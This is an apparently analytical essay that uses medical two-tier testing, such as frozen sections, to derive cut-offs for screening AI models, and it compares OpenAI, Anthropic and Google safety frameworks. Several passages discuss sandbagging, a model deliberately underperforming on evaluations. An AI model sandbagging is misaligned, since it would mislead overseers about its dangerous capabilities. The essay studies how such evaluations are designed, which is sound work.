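Thyroid surgeons often plan from the start for a possible second operation. Benign and malignant follicular tumours may look the same under the microscope, except where a malignant one has broken through its capsule or into a blood vessel, and the pathologist cannot check the whole capsule during an operation. The surgeon can remove the half of the gland that contains the tumour, wait for the permanent section, and remove the other half later if the section shows a cancer that requires it.

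*Current Evidence, Selective Indications, and the Role of Lymph-Node Assessment in Intraoperative Frozen Section in Thyroid Cancer Surgery* reviews guidelines on using frozen sections when a needle sample has not shown whether a thyroid nodule is cancerous. According to the American Thyroid Association's 2015 guidelines, a frozen section may occasionally confirm cancer in such a nodule, so that the surgeon can remove the whole gland in the same operation, but the guidelines do not recommend using it routinely for this purpose. Poland's 2022 guidelines do not mention frozen sections.

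Surgeons increasingly prefer the smaller operation even when they already know the tumour is cancer. For low-risk cancers of 2 to 4 cm in one half of the gland, the association's 2015 guidelines allowed surgeons to remove either half or all of the gland in the first operation. According to *2025 American Thyroid Association Management Guidelines for Adult Patients With Differentiated Thyroid Cancer*, a commentary for surgeons, the 2025 guidelines state that removing half "may be the preferred initial surgical treatment" because the risks and side effects are significantly lower. The surgeon should warn the patient that a second operation may follow. If removing half the gland is the right first operation for many confirmed cancers, a frozen section that confirms cancer will change the surgeon's plan less often.

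Doctors usually treat a suspicious mole in stages too. They cut out the whole mole with a narrow rim of skin and send it for a permanent section. If it is a melanoma, they operate again to remove a wider margin, based on how deep the tumour goes. A frozen section would add little and could use up tissue that the pathologist needs for measuring depth. This supports the Brazilian Society of Pathology's advice against freezing a suspected melanoma.

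Frozen sections can also be unnecessary for ovarian tumours. Ratnavelu and colleagues consider one unnecessary when the surgeon can already see that cancer has spread through the abdomen. The Mumbai cancer centre that Maheshwari and colleagues studied limited the test to three groups: women whose tumours looked benign but who had raised blood levels of CA-125, a protein associated with ovarian cancer; women who had previously had cancer elsewhere; and young women whose fertility surgeons planned to preserve. In each group, an unexpected result could change the operation.

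### Choosing the error that can be undone

These examples support the rule that, when the quick result is unclear, surgeons should prefer the option whose error they can correct later. A thyroid surgeon can remove the second half of the gland next month but cannot put it back. Similarly, a doctor can later widen the margin around a mole, and a gynaecologist can remove an ovary in a second operation. The quick test is worth running only if one of its possible results would change this plan.

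The rule works less well for ovarian tumours because both errors do harm. Waiting is the easier error to correct, but correcting it may require another major operation or chemotherapy. For a frail woman of 75, a second anaesthetic may be so dangerous that she has only one realistic chance of surgery. Losing her womb and ovaries would harm her much less than it would harm a woman of 30 who wants children, so staging her at once can be the better choice even though it is permanent. The choice of default therefore depends on the size and likelihood of each harm as well as on whether it can be reversed, and the next section shows how to weigh them.

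Removing the mass and waiting also depends on the slow test, the permanent section. Every woman in the Cochrane review had one, usually within days, and surgeons could act on the result. Without that result, surgeons who waited would in effect be treating every borderline reading as harmless.

With AI models, the reversible choice is usually also the safer one. A company that holds back a model can still release it later. If it publishes the model's weights (the files needed to run it), it cannot recall the copies. If it keeps the model on its own servers, it can withdraw access but cannot undo harm that users have already done. Releasing a model this way during the full evaluation is comparable to removing the mass and waiting for the final pathology result, but only if the evaluation finishes soon and the company is prepared to withdraw the model if the result is bad.

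## Where should the cut-offs lie, and when is caution the right default?

A developer that screens its models needs two cut-offs. It releases models that score below the lower one without further testing and treats those that score above the upper one as dangerous. Models in the grey zone between them go to full evaluation. Statisticians, engineers and doctors have worked out how to place such cut-offs by weighing the effort of gathering more evidence against the harm of being wrong.

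### Tests with three outcomes

Armitage's encyclopedia article *Sequential Analysis* describes an early form of two-tier testing, which Dodge and Romig devised for factory inspection in 1929. An inspector took one sample from each batch of goods, and took a second only if the first was inconclusive.

During the Second World War, the US Navy compared two projectile designs by fixing the number of test firings in advance, say 1,000. It would prefer design A if A won more than 53% of them and design B if A won less than 47%, with no verdict in between. A Navy captain objected that an experienced officer could often see the answer after a few hundred rounds. Milton Friedman and Allen Wallis of the government's Statistical Research Group could not solve the problem and took it to the statistician Abraham Wald, as Coleman recounts in *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman*.

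Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945) set out the theory of tests in which the tester, after each observation, accepts the hypothesis, rejects it, or takes another observation. The tester decides beforehand how much risk of each kind of error is acceptable (Wald, *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action*, 1945). Suppose a developer can accept restricting 5% of safe models and clearing 1% of dangerous ones. By Wald's formulas, it should restrict a model once the results are about 20 times as probable from a dangerous model as from a safe one (0.99 ÷ 0.05). It should clear the model once they are about 95 times as probable from a safe one (0.95 ÷ 0.01), and otherwise keep testing. *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* (Wald and Wolfowitz, 1948) proved that no test with error rates this low needs fewer observations on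 average.

Wald's method leaves open how to choose the two error rates, and Armitage calls that choice arbitrary. Later work replaced them with losses.

C. K. Chow, an engineer, worked out when a machine that recognises printed characters should decline to classify a smudged letter. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, state the rule that the machine should decline whenever the probability of the more likely answer is below a threshold, which depends on how bad declining is compared with making an error. If declining is a fifth as bad as an error, the machine should answer only when that probability is above 80%. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) also derives the general relation between the share of cases a machine declines and the share it gets wrong.

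Chow counted all errors as equally bad, which is a poor assumption for cancer or dangerous AI models. *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (Hu, 2011) gives the version for unequal errors. Each cut-off then depends on the harm of a refusal divided by the harm of the error it avoids.

Pauker and Kassirer, two physicians, brought the same reasoning to medicine in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). They derived two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. Below the "testing" threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the "test-treatment" threshold, the doctor should treat without testing. The test is worth doing only when the probability lies between the two thresholds.

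### Deriving the cut-offs

Let *p* be the chance that an AI model is dangerous, given its quick-screen result. Let *M* be the loss from releasing a dangerous model and *R* the loss from restricting a safe one, either by holding it back or by adding safeguards it does not need. Let *c* be the loss from running a full evaluation, including the delay. All three losses are in the same unit. Assume for now that the full evaluation is always right.

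If the developer releases the model, the expected loss is *pM*, because the loss *M* arises only if the model is dangerous. If it restricts the model, the expected loss is (1 − *p*)*R*. A full evaluation costs *c* either way, and the developer then makes the right decision. So:

- releasing is better than evaluating when *pM* < *c*, which means *p* < *c*/*M*
- restricting is better than evaluating when (1 − *p*)*R* < *c*, which means *p* > 1 − *c*/*R*
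- evaluating is best in between.

With *M* = 1,000, *R* = 20 and *c* = 2, the cut-offs are 0.002 and 0.9. The developer has to be 99.8% sure that a model is safe before releasing it on the quick screen alone, but only 90% sure that it is dangerous before restricting it. The requirement for release is stricter because releasing a dangerous model is 50 times as bad as restricting a safe one.

A grey zone exists only if the lower cut-off is below the upper one, which requires *c*/*M* + *c*/*R* < 1. With these values of *M* and *R*, the evaluation's cost *c* must be less than about 19.6. Above that, the developer does better to decide on the quick screen alone. The zone also narrows as *c* rises towards this limit. Doubling *c* to 4, for example, moves the cut-offs to 0.004 and 0.8. Coleman shows the same effect in Wald's problem when each observation costs more.

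*Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* (Böttcher and Felder, 2025) applies this kind of arithmetic to prostate cancer. If a biopsy benefits a man with cancer four times as much as it harms a man without cancer, testing is worthwhile only when the chance of cancer is between roughly 10% and 50%. German men's ten-year risk is at most 6.7% at the ages the paper lists, so on these assumptions men should not have the tests routinely.

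*M* is the harm that restriction would prevent, which may be less than all the harm a dangerous model would do. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* gives an example in which an undetected disease does 95 units of harm, a detected one still does 15, and an unneeded intervention does 5. Intervening when the disease is present therefore prevents 80 units of harm, so it is worthwhile when the risk of disease is above 5 ÷ (5 + 80), or 5.9%. Similarly, if thieves might steal an AI model despite its restriction, *M* should exclude the harm they would do.

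*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) warns against counting an outcome twice, in both the probability and the loss. If "dangerous" means able to help a novice make a biological weapon, *M* is the average loss across releases, including the many after which nobody tries to make one. If "dangerous" means that an attack will follow, *p* already allows for those cases, and *M* should be the full loss from an attack.

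### What to do while the evaluation runs

A developer with a grey-zone model also has to decide what to do with it until the full evaluation is finished. Restricting it is better than releasing it when (1 − *p*)*R* < *pM*, or equivalently when *p* > *R*/(*R* + *M*). With the same numbers, this threshold is 20 ÷ 1,020, or about 0.02.

Doctors use this threshold when no further test is available. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes how an available test replaces it with two thresholds, a lower one above which doctors test and a higher one above which they treat without testing. If there is a grey zone between these two, the original threshold always lies within it, so a conservative default is not necessarily right across the whole zone. A model with a 1% chance of being dangerous is worth a full evaluation, but on these numbers the developer should release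 it while the evaluation runs.

That conclusion holds only if the developer can undo the release. Suppose the evaluation takes a twentieth of the time over which *R* and *M* build up. Over that period, the loss from holding back a safe model is 1 and the loss from releasing a dangerous one is 50, so the threshold is still about 2%. But if the developer publishes the model's weights, it cannot take them back, so releasing a dangerous model risks the full loss of 1,000 from the first day. The threshold then drops to 1 ÷ 1,001, or 0.1%, which is below the bottom of the grey zone.

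The same is true whatever the numbers. In the grey zone, the expected harm from release outweighs the burden of the evaluation. If a developer makes a permanent release before the evaluation is done, a bad result will come too late to prevent any of that harm. Caution is therefore the right default across the entire grey zone for a release that nobody can undo.

A model that stays on the company's servers falls somewhere between these cases. The more permanent harm users could do before the company withdraws access, the lower the threshold for holding the model back should be.

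Irreversible harm can also make *M* itself much larger. If society could never recover from a disaster, *M* has to include everything lost afterwards.

### A thousand model versions

An invented example shows how the two tiers work together. A developer screens 1,000 model versions, of which 20 are dangerous.

| Screen result | Dangerous | Safe | Total | Chance that a version is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
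| Flagged | 15 | 10 | 25 | 60% |
| Grey | 4 | 88 | 92 | 4.3% |
| Cleared | 1 | 882 | 883 | 0.1% |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 | 2% |

The full evaluation catches 90% of the dangerous versions it examines, and for simplicity we assume it never raises a false alarm. The next table compares five policies, using the same values of *M*, *R* and *c*. In the first three, the developer restricts every flagged version and releases every cleared one.

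| Policy | Dangerous versions released | Safe versions restricted | Full evaluations | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat grey as safe | 5 | 10 | 0 | 5,200 |
| Treat grey as dangerous | 1 | 98 | 0 | 2,960 |
| Evaluate grey versions | 1.4 | 10 | 92 | 1,784 |
| Evaluate grey and flagged versions | 2.9 | 0 | 117 | 3,134 |
| Evaluate every version | 2 | 0 | 1,000 | 4,000 |

Treating grey versions as dangerous prevents four dangerous releases but restricts 88 more safe versions. Surgeons face the same trade-off with borderline ovarian tumours. Evaluating the grey versions is better than either default. The evaluation misses 10% of the four dangerous versions on average, so it lets through slightly more danger than restricting every grey version, but it allows all 88 safe ones to be released. The developer should hold the grey versions back until they have been evaluated, because 4.3% of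 them are dangerous, which is above the 2% threshold.

If the full evaluation caught fewer than about 61% of the dangerous grey versions, the developer would do better to restrict all 92. This threshold applies to the catch rate on grey versions, which may be lower than the overall rate if whatever made them hard for the quick screen to classify also makes them hard for the full evaluation.

The fourth policy is worse than simply restricting everything in the grey zone, which may seem odd. Flagged versions have a 60% chance of being dangerous, below the upper cut-off of 90%, so the earlier rule would send them to full evaluation. But that rule assumed a perfect evaluation. Böttcher and Felder give the formulas for an imperfect one. If the evaluation catches a share *s* of dangerous models and raises no false alarms, they become:

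lower cut-off = *c* ÷ (*sM*)

upper cut-off = (*R* − *c*) ÷ [*R* + (1 − *s*)*M*]

With *s* = 0.9, the lower cut-off rises only from 0.2% to 0.22%, but the upper one falls from 90% to 15%. A flagged version that passes the evaluation still has a 13% chance of being dangerous, far above the 2% at which the developer should restrict it. The developer should therefore restrict it whether or not it passes, so there is no reason to run the evaluation. A book from the National Academies Press gives the medical example of a patient whose chance of disease is 98% after an abnormal exercise test and 76% after a normal one. Many physicians would not think that test worth doing for diagnosis.

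Requiring both tests to agree before restricting a model generally means missing more dangerous models than either test would miss alone. Böttcher and Felder show that if the two tests err independently, their combined sensitivity is the product of their individual sensitivities. For example, two blood tests for prostate cancer that catch 91% and 51% of cases on their own catch only 46% if both have to be positive. In return, they correctly clear 87% of men without cancer, compared with 40% and 78% separately.

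### Errors that the second tier cannot correct

The one dangerous version that the screen cleared never reaches the full evaluation. Even if the evaluation were perfect, the developer would still release that version. For the system as a whole:

share of dangerous models missed = share the screen clears + (share it leaves grey × share of those the full evaluation misses)

Here, the total is 5% + (20% × 10%) = 7%. Raising the catch rate of the full evaluation from 90% to 99% would reduce the total only to 5.2%. Moving the wrongly cleared version into the grey zone would reduce it to 2.5%, without any improvement in the evaluation.

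The developer could do this by lowering the screen's lower cut-off, which would also send more safe versions to full evaluation. With a 90% catch rate, sending the last dangerous version to full evaluation is worth 900, enough to justify up to 450 extra evaluations at a cost of 2 each. Evaluating all 883 cleared versions would cost 1,766, which is too much, but a better screen might rank the dangerous version among the 450 most suspicious of them.

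For this reason, developers should keep the scores behind the three labels. Mungan, in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*, shows that Pauker and Kassirer's method recommends too little testing when it treats a graded test as a fixed yes-or-no test. The grey versions in the example will not all have a 4.3% risk. Some may be below 2%, and the developer could release those during the evaluation if it can withdraw them later.

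Hospitals can more easily find cases that the quick test wrongly cleared, because they normally make a permanent section even when the frozen section looks benign. A developer that skips the full evaluation of models that pass the first screen to save money will not find out which of them it should have stopped.

### When the probability is uncertain

The example gives exact values for *p*, but a developer has only an estimate. A single decision with known losses should depend on the average of the values *p* might have, weighted by how likely each is. Doubt about the screen can greatly raise that average.

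Suppose a cleared model has a 0.1% chance of being dangerous if the screen works. If the screen has failed, perhaps because the model is sandbagging (performing below its ability), the chance is 5%. A developer that sees a 10% chance that the screen has failed should estimate the risk as 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5%, or 0.59%. This is nearly three times the lower cut-off, so the model belongs in the grey zone despite its clean score. Because the lower cut-off is so close to zero, a risk estimate near it can be much too low but only slightly too high.

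*Multiple Reject Thresholds* finds that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and refusals when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Its evidence comes from classifying remote-sensing images, where answers are much easier to check than they are when screening for dangerous capabilities.

Chow's rule depends only on which side of each cut-off the probability *p* lies, as Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020) point out in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, so the developer does not need to know *p* exactly. If the upper cut-off is 0.8, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision.

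This helps much more at the top of the scale than at the bottom. To be 95% confident that fewer than 0.2% of cleared models are dangerous, a developer would have to fully evaluate about 1,500 of them and find none dangerous. Gray Swan's tracker covers 78 models from many companies. Any claim that a model falls below the lower cut-off therefore has to rest partly on other evidence, such as the model's size or its similarity to earlier models.

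### Can anyone put a number on a catastrophe?

Many readers will object that nobody knows *M* or *p* for the worst risks. Armitage writes more generally that specifying prior probabilities and losses "may be prohibitively difficult" in most scientific work. There are no past AI catastrophes to count, and reasonable estimates of *M* could differ a thousandfold.

The choice of *M* also makes a large difference. The next table keeps *R* at 20, *c* at 2 and the evaluation's catch rate at 90%. The middle column assumes the developer can withdraw the model.

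| *M* | Release without evaluation below | Restrict during the evaluation above | Restrict without evaluation above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.2% | 17% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 0.22% | 2.0% | 15% |
| 10,000 | 0.022% | 0.20% | 1.8% |

One response is to set the cut-offs without estimating how harmful each kind of error is. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) does this by limiting the share of cases in each class that a classifier may refuse to decide. A developer could similarly work out how many full evaluations its staff can manage and use them on the models it is least sure about. This is practical, but the number of staff then determines how much risk the company takes.

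Any fixed cut-off implies values for the losses, whether or not anyone has written them down. *A New Strategy of Cost-Free Learning in the Class Imbalance Problem* (2013) gives formulas for calculating "equivalent" costs from thresholds. Under the simple rule for a perfect evaluation, *M* is *c* divided by the lower cut-off. If a company releases models with less than a 5% chance of being dangerous, restricts those above 50%, and fully evaluates the rest at $1 million each, it is acting as though releasing a dangerous model would cost $20 million and restricting a safe one would cost $2 million. Few people would accept the $20 million figure if the dangerous model could help someone make a biological weapon.

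In 2013, the European Society of Cardiology recommended testing for stable coronary artery disease when its probability was between 15% and 85%. The society chose this range because the tests were about 85% accurate, so doctors would make fewer mistakes outside it if they didn't test. Böttcher and Felder note that the society implicitly assumed that treating a healthy patient does as much harm as treating a sick one does good. It appears to have made this value judgement while trying only to minimise errors.

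Working backwards from two cut-offs reveals only the ratios between *M*, *R* and *c*, and Hu shows that different sets of costs can lead to the same decisions. The result also depends on the assumption that an evaluation costs the same for safe and dangerous models. But even a rough ratio gives outsiders something to dispute.

An easier way to get *M*, which avoids putting a price on a catastrophe, is to ask a developer how many full evaluations it would pay for to find one dangerous model. Böttcher and Felder cite a urologist who would do no more than ten ultrasound examinations to find one cancer, if the ultrasound were perfect. They took this to mean that finding a cancer was worth ten times the burden of the test. Similarly, if the developer's answer is 500, the lower cut-off is 1 in 500, or 0.2%.

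The reply shows that a developer must choose these values, but not which values are right. Still, the decision may not require much precision. In the 1,000-version example, the developer should release cleared versions without evaluation if *M* is below about 2,000, and evaluate them if it is higher. Above about 4,000, the developer should also restrict all the grey versions, because an evaluation that misses 10% is no longer good enough to justify releasing them. Since *R* is 20, the developer only has to judge whether releasing a dangerous model is more than about 100 or 200 times as bad as restricting a safe one.

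For a model that could help cause mass deaths, a lower ratio is hard to justify. The quick screen could then flag models but not clear them, unless dangerous models are much rarer than the 2% in the example. A lower *p* can offset a higher *M*, because the expected loss from release depends on their product.

The threshold also depends on whose losses are counted. Djulbegovic and colleagues adjust the medical threshold for how strongly a patient feels about each harm, and the same patient bears the harms of both the disease and the treatment. An AI company bears most of *R* and *c* itself, while a catastrophe would mainly harm other people. If *M* is 1,000 and the company counts only a tenth of it, its threshold for holding a model back during the evaluation rises from 2% to 17%. It would still evaluate the 92 grey versions in the example, but would release them all while waiting for the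 results.

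## Do AI developers already test in two tiers?

Three of the largest developers do, at least on paper. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic (which makes the Claude models) have each published a policy that combines quick tests with slower ones. The policies differ in what triggers the slow test and in what happens if the result is still unclear.

The clearest comparison is between OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) and version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Anthropic replaced version 2.2 in February 2026, but that version is a useful standard for judging the others because it contained an explicit conservative default.

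Each policy sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer promises stronger safeguards. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry is the ability to give a novice "meaningful" help in making a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's equivalent was the ability to "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them. The companies can't test this directly by letting a novice build a weapon, so they test for skills that would go with the ability, such as solving problems in a laboratory procedure.

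### What sends a model to the slow test

Before release, OpenAI runs automated tests, which it calls "scalable evaluations", on every model its framework covers. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score chosen in advance at which the model may have reached a capability threshold. The second tier is "deep dives", such as expert red-teaming, laboratory studies and assessments by outside organisations. OpenAI adopted this arrangement because it was releasing models more often and needed tests that could keep up. It also plans periodic deep dives to check that the automated tests are accurate.

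An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reads the results and chooses what to do next, so a high score does not automatically lead to a deep dive. The committee can conclude that the model has crossed the capability threshold, or ask for a deep dive if it needs more evidence. If the scores stayed below their indicative thresholds, it can conclude that the model has not crossed the capability threshold and recommend no further action.

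In 2025, Anthropic used a preliminary assessment to decide whether a model needed a comprehensive one. The decision depended on how much the model had improved on the last one to have had a comprehensive assessment, not on how dangerous it looked. One trigger was a fourfold increase in "effective compute" on automated tests in risky subjects. Effective compute counts better methods as extra computing power, so doubling both the computing power and the efficiency of the methods is a fourfold increase. The other trigger was six months' progress in fine-tuning, prompting and similar techniques, which Anthropic measured by the calendar because it had no better measure. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could also order a comprehensive assessment at any time.

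This design kept small improvements from adding up unnoticed. If four successive versions each had 1.5 times the effective compute of the one before, the fourth would have about five times the effective compute of the last fully tested model. It would need a comprehensive assessment, even though no single step came near a fourfold increase. The six-month rule also covered unchanged models, because people learn to get more out of an old model.

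The drawback was that a model close to a capability threshold could go without further testing if it was only twice as capable as the last fully tested one. To partly address this, Anthropic let its Responsible Scaling Officer limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase when a comprehensive assessment put a model just below a threshold. The limit would last until stronger safeguards were ready.

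Google does a full "critical capability assessment" before first releasing a new frontier model outside the company, though it may exempt low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. The quick tests matter mainly for later versions. Google checks whether a later version's capabilities have changed materially by looking at features such as the model's size and origin and its scores on general benchmarks. It may then run light-weight versions of its "early warning evaluations", including automated benchmarks, to confirm that the model is still below the thresholds. A later version needs another full assessment only if it is materially more capable and Google believes the gain could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk.

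Google therefore treats a model's newness as grounds for full evaluation whatever its score, much as a large mucinous tumour calls for caution even when the frozen section is read as benign. This approach works only if updated models are usually similar enough to their predecessors for a light check to be sufficient.

### A warning now or a warning in advance

OpenAI's indicative thresholds and Google's alert thresholds differ in timing, though they look similar. A score at OpenAI's indicative threshold means the model may already have reached a dangerous level. A score at Google's alert threshold means the model may reach that level before Google's next full assessment. The gap between the alert threshold and the dangerous level is called the safety buffer.

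In an invented example, a score of 80 on some test marks the dangerous level, scores rise five points a month, and Google does a full assessment every three months. The alert threshold should then be no higher than 65. If progress doubles to ten points a month, Google has to lower the threshold to 50 or do a full assessment every six weeks. The framework provides for both responses.

Nobody knows exactly which score corresponds to the dangerous level or how fast scores will rise. Anthropic's first policy also had a buffer, expressed as a sixfold increase in scale. In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that it had not designed its evaluations in one domain to establish that buffer. Its methods could not predict buffers with confidence, so it relied on observation and rough predictions. Google's buffer has the same problem and will be least reliable when progress suddenly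 speeds up.

### Who decides

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the evidence of safety was good enough and whether to release the model. Before going ahead, they had to share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company. Google's framework lets "the appropriate governance function" exempt a low-risk release from full assessment.

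Outside experts can contribute at all three companies, but at OpenAI and Anthropic executives make the final decision. They may set the cut-offs too high, as the previous section explained, because most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. A written rule for unclear results is one way to limit this.

### What happens when the result is unclear

Anthropic's 2025 rule put the burden of proof on the company. To keep a model under its ordinary safeguards, Anthropic had to show that the model was unlikely to reach any capability threshold. The case had four parts:

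- a map of the likeliest and most serious ways someone could misuse the model
- tests giving strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills
- a demonstration that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources could not draw out useful help, even from a version without safety training
- a forecast of whether the results would change before the next round of testing.

If Anthropic could not make this case, it promised to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". It would apply the stronger safeguards and check that the model did not need even stronger ones. Anthropic foresaw that it might do this for a "substantial period" with models not demonstrably close to the threshold.

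If the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic could use temporary measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some answers or sending questions on some subjects to a weaker model. If these were not enough, it would withdraw the model and replace it with a less capable one. The default therefore did not have to keep a model from the public. This lowers *R*, the previous section's term for the loss from restricting a safe model, and so makes caution worthwhile at a lower probability of danger.

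A surgeon needs a default only until the permanent section is ready. Anthropic's rule also applied when the slow test had finished and the answer was still unclear. The company could not release a new model while waiting for the result either, because the policy first required it to show that the model was far enough below the threshold or put the stronger safeguards in place.

OpenAI's framework has no comparable rule for most unclear results. The company makes a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, including how sound the tests were. For sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, it proposes a conservative default: if testers cannot overcome the sandbagging, they may use a cautious upper estimate of what the model would have scored had it tried. A model that scores 40 but may be underperforming by as much as 25 points would then count as a 65. OpenAI also starts work on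 safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, before any formal decision, which makes it easier to be cautious later.

When a model reaches one of Google's alert thresholds, the company assesses how close the model is to the dangerous level and draws up a response plan, usually centred on stronger security and safeguards. Google's caution lies in the timing of this alert, since the model should still be below the dangerous level if the safety buffer is wide enough. But Google accepts the risk of any model for which its assessment "indicates" that no threshold has been reached, whereas Anthropic had to show that reaching one was unlikely. An inconclusive assessment would have failed Anthropic's standard, while Google's framework has no fixed rule for that case.

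None of the three policies gives a probability for its standard. With the invented losses used earlier, a developer that has to choose between releasing and restricting a model should restrict it if the chance of danger is above about 2%. An executive who took "unlikely" to mean less than 10% could follow Anthropic's rule and still release models with nearly five times that chance of danger.

The previous section also found that caution is warranted throughout the grey zone when a release can't be undone, such as when a company publishes a model's weights. OpenAI treats publishing the weights of an existing model as a change that may need new tests, and it expects testers to try fine-tuning the model, as outsiders could. Google can accept weaker protection of the weights if it judges that the benefits of an open release outweigh the risks. Neither company has a fixed rule against publishing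 the weights of a model whose results are unclear. Anthropic's old default would in practice have prevented such a release, because the stronger safeguards for biological and chemical weapons included protecting the weights from theft.

### Can the threshold move after a model reaches it?

If a model reaches an alert threshold but Google finds that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the dangerous level, Google's response plan may include "updating the alert threshold".

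Moving the threshold is sometimes reasonable, because a score matters only as evidence of how likely a model is to be dangerous. If the full assessment shows that a benchmark was easier than it looked, the same score is weaker evidence of danger, and keeping the old threshold would cause false alarms about every later model. Moving the threshold corrects the test if the acceptable level of risk stays the same, but weakens it if the company is moving it in order to accept more risk.

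Outsiders may find these two hard to tell apart, and one harmless model is weak evidence for changing the threshold. Even if 20 unrelated models reached the alert threshold and all proved harmless, the standard calculation would show with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 14% of models with such scores are dangerous. A company that raises its threshold after a single false alarm needs other evidence, such as a flaw in the test.

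OpenAI's rules for measuring capabilities do not cover changing an indicative threshold after a model has reached it. The Safety Advisory Group has less need to change the threshold because it can give a score little weight if it thinks the test was poor.

Anthropic wrote its triggers into the policy itself, so it had to issue a new version to change them, which it did in October 2024. It disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months. Its reason was that rushed testers bring out less of what a model can do, which is a real danger because it makes the model look safer than it is. Anthropic was relaxing a deadline it had just missed, but the public record lets others judge its explanation.

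Developers can also keep a threshold in place but relax what they require when a model crosses it. OpenAI may reduce its safeguards if another company releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change will not meaningfully add to the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other company's. Google considers what other public models can do when it decides how much risk remains.

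### What had changed by December 2026

Version 3 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* dropped the preliminary and comprehensive assessments. It also dropped the promise to act as though a model had passed the threshold when that was unclear. Anthropic made these changes partly because it did not want to bind itself to standards its competitors might ignore. Version 3.4 (2026), which took effect on 8 July, requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and some internal ones. If it releases a model "significantly more capable" than those whose risks it has already analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis of that model too. It has 30 days to do the same for an internal model that poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds.

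Anthropic still compares new models with earlier ones to decide which get extra attention, and it still has to conduct a review at regular intervals. But "significantly" has no numerical threshold, and the result is now a published argument about risk instead of a fixed set of safeguards. The burden of proof remains mainly in Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry, which say that a developer "should make a strong argument" that its models will not make a catastrophe more likely. Anthropic does not promise to follow these recommendations unilaterally.

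Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its existing stronger safeguards for models that could help people make known chemical or biological weapons. An unclear result at that threshold therefore matters less for a model that has these safeguards anyway. Version 3.4 also adds checks on the company. The board and the trust must approve a Risk Report if the decision to proceed depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks. An outside reviewer will check about once a year whether Anthropic has followed its own procedures, but not whether its judgements were right.

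OpenAI announced a revision of its Preparedness Framework in August 2026, after saying it could not rule out the highest level of cyber capability in its upcoming Astra model. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was already under way. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated 17 November, still sorts its tests by the old framework's "High" and "Critical" levels, and OpenAI does not appear to have published a new framework by early December.

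OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026 to explain how it meets California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. This framework covers single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage, whereas the Preparedness Framework covers disasters that cause thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI (2026) still calls the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach.

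The European code also has two tiers. It lets companies monitor a model during its life with lighter evaluations, such as automated tests, at points they define by measures such as time or computing power. Companies can use these tests between full risk assessments, but they must still complete a full assessment before putting the model on the European market. Google's procedure is similar.

In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI also says it has treated models as past a capability threshold when it could not rule this out. This is a conservative default, but OpenAI presents it as an example of past practice and does not promise to do the same for the next model. The framework also explains that some evaluations can help rule out a dangerous capability, but a high score on them does not prove that the model has it. Frozen sections of ovarian tumours, by contrast, are better at confirming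 cancer than at ruling it out.

| | OpenAI, version 2 | Anthropic, version 2.2 (replaced) | Anthropic, version 3.4 | Google, version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the closer look? | A request from the Safety Advisory Group | Fourfold effective compute, six months of better methods, or the Responsible Scaling Officer's order | The calendar, or release of a "significantly more capable" model | First outside release of a new frontier model, or a material gain that could undermine the case for accepting the risk |
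| Who decides? | Company leadership, on the group's advice | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two, sometimes with the board and trust | Google's internal governance function |
| What happens in the grey zone? | Case-by-case judgement | Anthropic acts as though the model has passed the threshold | Judgement, with published reasons | Further assessment and a response plan |
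| Can the trigger move after a model reaches it? | No stated rule | Only through a new version of the policy | Only through a new version, but the wording leaves room for judgement | Yes, if the model is still far from the dangerous level |

### A fixed default or a judgement?

Of these policies, only Anthropic's version 2.2 had a general conservative default for releasing models, and it is no longer in force. The others leave most of the grey zone to judgement, although Google's buffer and OpenAI's treatment of sandbagging build some caution into the measurements.

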